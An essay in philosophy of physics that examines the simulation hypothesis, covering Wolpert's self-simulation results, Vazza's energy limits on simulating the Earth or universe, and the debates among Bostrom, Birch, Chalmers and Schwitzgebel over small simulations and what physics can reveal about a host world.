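The program e gives the result of applying the procedure to e's own text. Let f(p, t) be the state, at time t, of a universe that contains a computer running program p. If that universe is computable, so is f. By Kleene's theorem, there is then a program e that calculates the future of a universe containing a computer running e.

The simulation has to run more slowly than the universe that contains it. If it takes ten seconds to simulate one second, then after 100 seconds the computer has simulated ten seconds, and the computer inside the simulation has simulated one. At any moment there is only a finite amount to calculate, but the memory needed keeps growing. The result therefore doesn't contradict Chalmers's doubt that a finite universe could simulate a copy of itself, because a universe with a fixed amount of memory does not satisfy the reverse thesis.

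Wolpert's results undermine the idea that each simulated world must be simpler or less powerful than the one that runs it. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), infinite chains of simulations are consistent with his framework, and it is unknown whether universes could simulate each other in a closed loop. Physicists therefore cannot use their universe's computing power to tell whether they are in a host world.

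They also cannot rely on a general test. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless this is true of all programs or of none. Wolpert uses the theorem to show that many questions about which programs simulate which universes are undecidable. Even direct access to a host computer might not help. Wolpert considers an encrypted simulation, in which only someone with the right key can interpret the computer's memory. If the simulators lost the key, our universe would keep running, but they could no longer observe anything in it.

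In a self-simulation, the universe and its simulated copy have the same laws and the same inhabitants. Wolpert concludes that both versions of a person are equally real and that it is meaningless to ask which of them is really you. The two universes are mathematically indistinguishable because the same mathematical description is true of both. But Wolpert chooses at the outset not to distinguish between "real" and simulated universes, so his mathematics could not have revealed such a difference. The description also omits the copy's dependence on a computer running in the universe around it. Because of that dependence, only the surrounding universe's laws could be fundamental.

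## What our physics can tell us about a world that simulates it

If our world is simulated, its laws depend on those of a host world, and physicists might hope to infer the host's laws from ours. They would naturally start by assuming that the two worlds have the same laws. Wolpert's theorem allows a universe to simulate itself if it has unlimited memory and time, but the theorem doesn't account for the energy that a computer needs.

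### The energy cost of a simulation

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates that cost. Vazza, an astrophysicist, starts from two results that link information to energy. The first limits the information that a region can hold. For a sphere of radius R that contains energy E (counting mass as energy), the maximum number of bits is

I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2).

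The second result is that a computer that erases a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is its absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza assumes a computer as cold as the relic radiation from the Big Bang, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so erasing a bit releases at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. He applies both results to three simulations.

| What the computer simulates | Finest detail | Bits | Minimum energy to encode them |
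|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres (the Planck length) | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² joules |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ joules |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, so the first simulation would need more than 10³⁰ times the energy available. Starting the second would use up the mass of about 140,000 suns, and Vazza expects each time step to need roughly as much again. By comparison, a study he cites estimates that a realistic computer the size of Jupiter could store about 10⁴⁷ bits.

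The third case allows for simulators who compute only the detail that experiments can reveal. Neutrinos from other galaxies pass through the Earth and reach detectors such as IceCube at the South Pole. The most energetic have about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Vazza argues that a simulation coarser than this would conflict with the neutrino data. (Some cosmic rays have more energy, but they probe only the atmosphere.) To estimate the information needed, he multiplies the figure for the Earth by the square of the ratio of the Planck length to this wavelength. The energy required is then only what the Sun emits in two minutes.

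The obstacle in this case is speed. Light crosses one of these wavelengths in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the computer has to update every bit about 2.4 × 10³¹ times per simulated second. Vazza considers the fastest computer that known physics might allow, a black hole. One with enough memory would have a radius of about a nanometre and could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit each second, depending on its temperature. At those speeds, one simulated second would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (The paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but the 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds it reports equal 1.3 million years.) Splitting the work among many processors would not help, because each would have less energy and run more slowly. Running the simulation in real time would take at least 10⁶⁶ watts, far more than all the stars in the visible universe emit.

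People inside such a simulation would not notice how slow it was, but it would be of little use to the simulators. If a black hole had been running at the faster rate since the Big Bang, it would have simulated less than three hours of the Earth's history.

Vazza concludes that it is "impossible for this Universe to be simulated by a universe sharing the same properties", whatever technology becomes available.

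### What the calculation assumes

Some of the figures are probably too high. The first formula gives the most information a region could hold, and ordinary matter holds far less. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a computer that used a thousand bits for each would need 10⁵³ bits, not 10⁷⁵. Vazza accepts that fewer bits might be enough, but doubts that the number could be several orders of magnitude lower. The heat limit applies only to bits a computer erases, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing its intermediate results. It would still have to erase bits to correct errors, as Vazza points out, but perhaps not all of them at every step. The low-resolution case also requires the finest detail everywhere in the Earth at all times, although a simulation might need it only along the paths of the neutrinos that detectors record.

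These objections matter less for the visible universe. A computer built from part of a universe cannot store the exact state of the whole, so a host universe with the same laws and amount of matter as ours could not simulate all of ours in full detail.

The more important assumption is that the host shares our laws. If our basic laws hold only because of a program, the host's computers may not have to obey the speed of light or the limits on information that we observe. Vazza's calculation therefore cannot show that our laws are fundamental, because it relies on the assumption that they also apply in any world that simulates ours.

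Vazza generated a million imaginary universes with the same equations as ours but different values for six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity. Each constant could vary over 20 orders of magnitude. Some of these universes could simulate the low-resolution Earth in real time with the equivalent of a one-gigawatt power station, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude, and Vazza did not check whether any of them could support life. He thinks we could not learn about a host with entirely different laws, just as conscious creatures in the video game *Pac-Man* could not work out from their maze that our world has gravity or a third dimension.

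The result is still useful as a conditional. If the programmers copied our laws from their own world, including the constants, they probably lack the computing power to simulate everything those laws describe and must take shortcuts. If the program does compute everything, the host's physics probably differs from ours. So if we live in a simulation, our physics is unlikely to be both a good guide to the host world and a complete account of what happens in ours.

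### Simulating only what people observe

Bostrom had already accepted that simulating a whole universe may be infeasible. In his FAQ, he says that critics such as Vazza miss the point, because a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. His 2003 paper estimated that simulating the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations in total, whereas Vazza estimates that a low-resolution Earth would take about 4 × 10⁸² operations for a single second.

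Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's article in the same journal. In their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they argue that the simulation is of experience, not physical reality. A video game can show a car hitting a wall without computing the wall's molecules. Similarly, a simulation could supply a photon when a physicist's instruments need one and otherwise leave the atom out. Edge and Brown expect that simulating experience would take little computation, and cite research suggesting that human behaviour uses only about 10 bits of information per second. But that figure measures what people take in and act on, not how much computation it takes to produce a conscious person or keep that person's surroundings consistent.

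Vazza briefly considered this possibility. He grants that physics cannot rule out a simulation of a single mind in which everything else is a detailed hallucination. But he argues that many people sharing one world need a consistent model of it, and that once they do experiments, the model soon grows to cover the whole Earth down to very small scales. Edge and Brown reply that he only asserts this. They say the records people compare have to agree, but the Earth's interior need not be simulated when nobody is probing it.

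They seem to be right about the interior of the Earth, though keeping the simulation consistent also takes computing power. Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions an exception for devices, such as computer chips, that use unobserved microscopic processes to produce results we can check. If a computer inside the simulation finds the two prime factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to check the answer, so the simulators have to find the factors too. One commenter in an online discussion of Birch's paper on the simulation argument proposes a test in which people would build systems whose behaviour is easy to verify but very hard to compute, and keep making them more demanding until a simulator with limited resources could no longer keep up.

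Bostrom thinks simulators could save computing power by preventing simulated civilizations from using too much of it, or by ending them soon after they start to. Most simulated civilizations would then never run simulations of their own. This is close to a testable prediction, because if humanity built enormous computers and they kept giving correct answers, that would count against a simulation with little computing power to spare, though not against one with plenty. Such limits would also weaken Bostrom's claim that approaching technological maturity without disaster would make it more likely that we are simulated. That progress would make early extinction less likely, but he also expects few simulated civilizations to achieve it.

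In a Mastodon post in April 2026, Vazza stood by his view, writing that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test and could not see how to test a simulation of one mind or a host with entirely different laws. The two sides therefore agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. The version Vazza tested makes a clear but probably false claim about the host. His calculation does not apply to the version that Edge and Brown defend, but that version predicts almost nothing beyond ordinary physics unless the simulators run short of resources or make a mistake.

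### Does the simulation argument undermine itself?

Bostrom's evidence about what computers can do comes from our physics, which may be misleading if we are simulated. Birch develops this objection by identifying three claims that cannot all be true:

- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computing.
- We have no evidence about whether we ourselves are simulated, so we cannot even tell whether we have unsimulated human hands.
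- We know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computing.

Bostrom needs the first claim to show that there could be many simulations. He needs the second to infer the probability that any one of us is simulated from the share of people who are. His analogy is a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you know nothing else, you should be 60% confident that you do. But this reasoning works only if you have no evidence about your own case. Bostrom would therefore have to reject the third claim, but it is hard to see how someone could know more about the ultimate limits of computers than about their own hands.

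Birch describes one situation in which this could happen, based on work by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose you have a simulated duplicate whose experiences match yours exactly. You can't tell which one you are, but your beliefs about the wider world may still be well founded, because you both hold them and one of you formed them by observing that world. If you learned that bananas look different to the duplicate, you could no longer trust your belief about their colour. Bostrom's argument requires simulated and unsimulated people to have equally accurate evidence about computing, though they needn't be exact duplicates. Birch sees no reason to expect this, since simulators could give their creations misleading physics.

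Birch argues that the host's computer could be less powerful than the computers that seem to exist in its simulation, because simulators could create that appearance by simulating the experiences of one person who reads about powerful computers. A simulated person can safely infer only that the host world was able to run at least one such simulation. They can't tell from this what the host's computer is made of, which laws it obeys or how many others exist.

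Bostrom answers the objection by arguing that at least one of his three propositions is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the underlying reality permits simulations, and his third proposition, that we are almost certainly simulated, is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is accurate and his original argument applies.

The first conditional has a gap. Being simulated doesn't imply that we are *almost certainly* simulated, because something can be true without our evidence making it probable. Birch instead states the third proposition as the claim that nearly all people with experiences like ours are simulated. That doesn't follow either, because the host might have run only one simulation. Only a weaker statement follows: we are simulated, or one of Bostrom's first two propositions is true, or nearly all people like us are simulated. Birch argues that this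 statement doesn't determine how confident anyone should be of being simulated.

A simple count suggests that Bostrom can recover more than this. Suppose the unsimulated world has our physics and contains 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one. If one in 100 simulated people observes physics like ours, there are ten of them for each unsimulated person who does, and someone with our evidence has a 91% chance of being simulated. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 9%. Host worlds with different physics can only raise these figures, because everyone in them who observes our physics is simulated. The argument therefore requires enough simulated people to have the same evidence as we do, even if that evidence misleads them about the host world.

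This repair needs a premise about what simulators choose to create, which Bostrom's two conditionals don't supply. Nearly everyone in simulations of the host's own history would observe the host's physics. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that most programs that simulate experience would make it much poorer and more chaotic than ours, and that we have no prior grounds for any view about simulators' aims. The count also treats each of us as a random member of the group that shares our evidence. Someone who thinks that seeing their hands is evidence that they have unsimulated hands will reject this. Without these premises, Bostrom's reply establishes only the four-way statement.

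### Boltzmann brains

Some physical theories raise a similar problem without any simulators. They predict that in an infinite space, random processes will occasionally assemble a short-lived brain complete with memories. Cosmologists call these Boltzmann brains, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Infinitely many would form, and they might greatly outnumber evolved brains, in which case each of us would seem likely to be one.

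The physicist Sean Carroll regards the belief that one is a Boltzmann brain as cognitively unstable, and Chalmers agrees. A Boltzmann brain's memories of learning physics are accidents that correspond to nothing, so anyone who concluded from physics that they were such a brain would have to give up that physics. This removes the reason for thinking that we are Boltzmann brains, though it does not prove that we are not.

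According to Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith thinks the simulation hypothesis is unstable in the same way. Chalmers replies that, given simulation realism, people in an ordinary simulation can trust their science, so accepting the hypothesis doesn't destroy the case for it.

This reply answers only part of Birch's objection. It defends our beliefs about our own world, including what our own computers can do, but Birch's doubt is about the host's computers. It also works only if our memories come from events in the simulation. In a simulation that began five minutes ago with invented memories, nobody would have tested the laws of physics, and the inhabitants would have no better reason to trust science than a Boltzmann brain has.

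### How much of the world a simulation might contain

In *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that we should take such cases seriously. A simulation might contain only one city, with screens at the edge, invented news from elsewhere and false memories for people who return from trips. It might have begun on 1 April 2024 with fossils and old buildings already in place. Or most of its people might be simple figures without experiences. Schwitzgebel gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of only about 0.1% to 1%. But he thinks if we are simulated, there is a substantial chance, perhaps 10%, 50% or 90%, that the simulation is small enough to make many of our everyday beliefs false.

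In *Reality+*, Chalmers objected that small simulations are less simple than global ones. A global simulation needs only a few laws and a starting state, while a simulated city needs false news and memories that never contradict one another. Schwitzgebel replies that simplicity of laws is only one kind of simplicity. A planet contains many more objects and people than a city, and simulating it would probably take more resources. Simulators who wanted only a city might need fewer resources if they faked the rest and repaired any inconsistencies afterwards.

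In his 2024 response, Chalmers asks where the fake material would come from. Suppose that only New York is simulated, and he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. Something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and a crude model would be easy to detect. The simulators would need a detailed model of Schwitzgebel, including the other people he mentions and shows on video. Since New Yorkers talk to people all over the world, the simulation would soon have to include billions. Simulators could avoid this by controlling people's minds directly, but Chalmers regards that as a different sceptical problem, which can arise with or without a simulation.

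He allows that a very small simulation could avoid the difficulty, such as one where a person wakes up in a dark room and thinks for a few minutes. But such simulations contain few people. Even if there were a million of these one-person simulations for every simulation of a planet with a billion inhabitants, a simulated person would still be a thousand times more likely to live on the planet.

Schwitzgebel had already considered this count, which also appears in *Reality+*. He accepts that it is a reason not to treat every simulation as equally likely to be ours, but thinks the resources needed for large simulations could outweigh it. Our own simulations are mostly small, and those that cover the whole planet, such as climate models, don't represent individual people. Chalmers answers that the million-to-one ratio already allows for the resources needed, and that most simulated people would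 live in small simulations only if these outnumbered large ones by about a billion to one. Nobody has data on the actual ratio. The two disagree only slightly, since Chalmers thinks that if we are simulated, the probability that we are in a small simulation is at least one in ten.

### Extending laws to unobserved places and times

Physicists regularly apply their laws to events that nobody saw. In 1987 detectors on Earth recorded a burst of neutrinos a few hours before light arrived from an exploding star in a nearby galaxy. Astronomers concluded that the star's core had collapsed about 168,000 years earlier, under the same laws that hold here. If our world were a simulation that began in 1900, the core would never have collapsed, and the program would only have produced the signals that a collapse would have caused.

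Extending a law in this way involves two claims. The first is that anyone who investigates will find results that fit the law, which could be true even in a small simulation if the simulators do their work well. The second is that something happened in the unobserved place or time and obeyed the law, which would be false wherever the program computed nothing.

Chalmers's point about memories and records supports the existence of distant people more than it supports this second claim. To produce a convincing video call from California, simulators need a good model of how a person talks and looks, but they don't need to compute the atoms in that person's house. A simulation could therefore contain billions of people, which Chalmers would count as large, and still leave out most of the physics.

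Published probabilities give a rough idea of how much doubt this creates. By Schwitzgebel's figures, the chance that we live in a very small simulation is between 0.01% and 0.9%. Chalmers is more optimistic that a simulation would be large, but he gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of at least 25% or so, which makes his overall figure for a very small simulation at least 2.5%. The doubt is larger for events such as the motion of individual atoms in the Earth's core. Bostrom expects most simulations to omit such details, so for someone who agrees with him, the chance that these atoms are not moving is nearly as high as the chance that we are simulated.

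Astronomers expect the Sun to shine for another five billion years, but in a simulation this holds only if the computer keeps running, and we could not tell from the simulated physics that it was about to stop. Our long record of stable laws is some evidence against a very brief simulation, but only if the program did not start with that record and our memories of compiling it already in place.

None of this gives physicists a reason to change the equations they use for prediction. A law restricted to places where somebody is looking would fit the data no better than a universal one, and it would need an extra rule about what counts as looking. How confident physicists should be that the universal law also holds where nobody looks depends on how likely they think it is that a program is simulating the world and leaving things out there.
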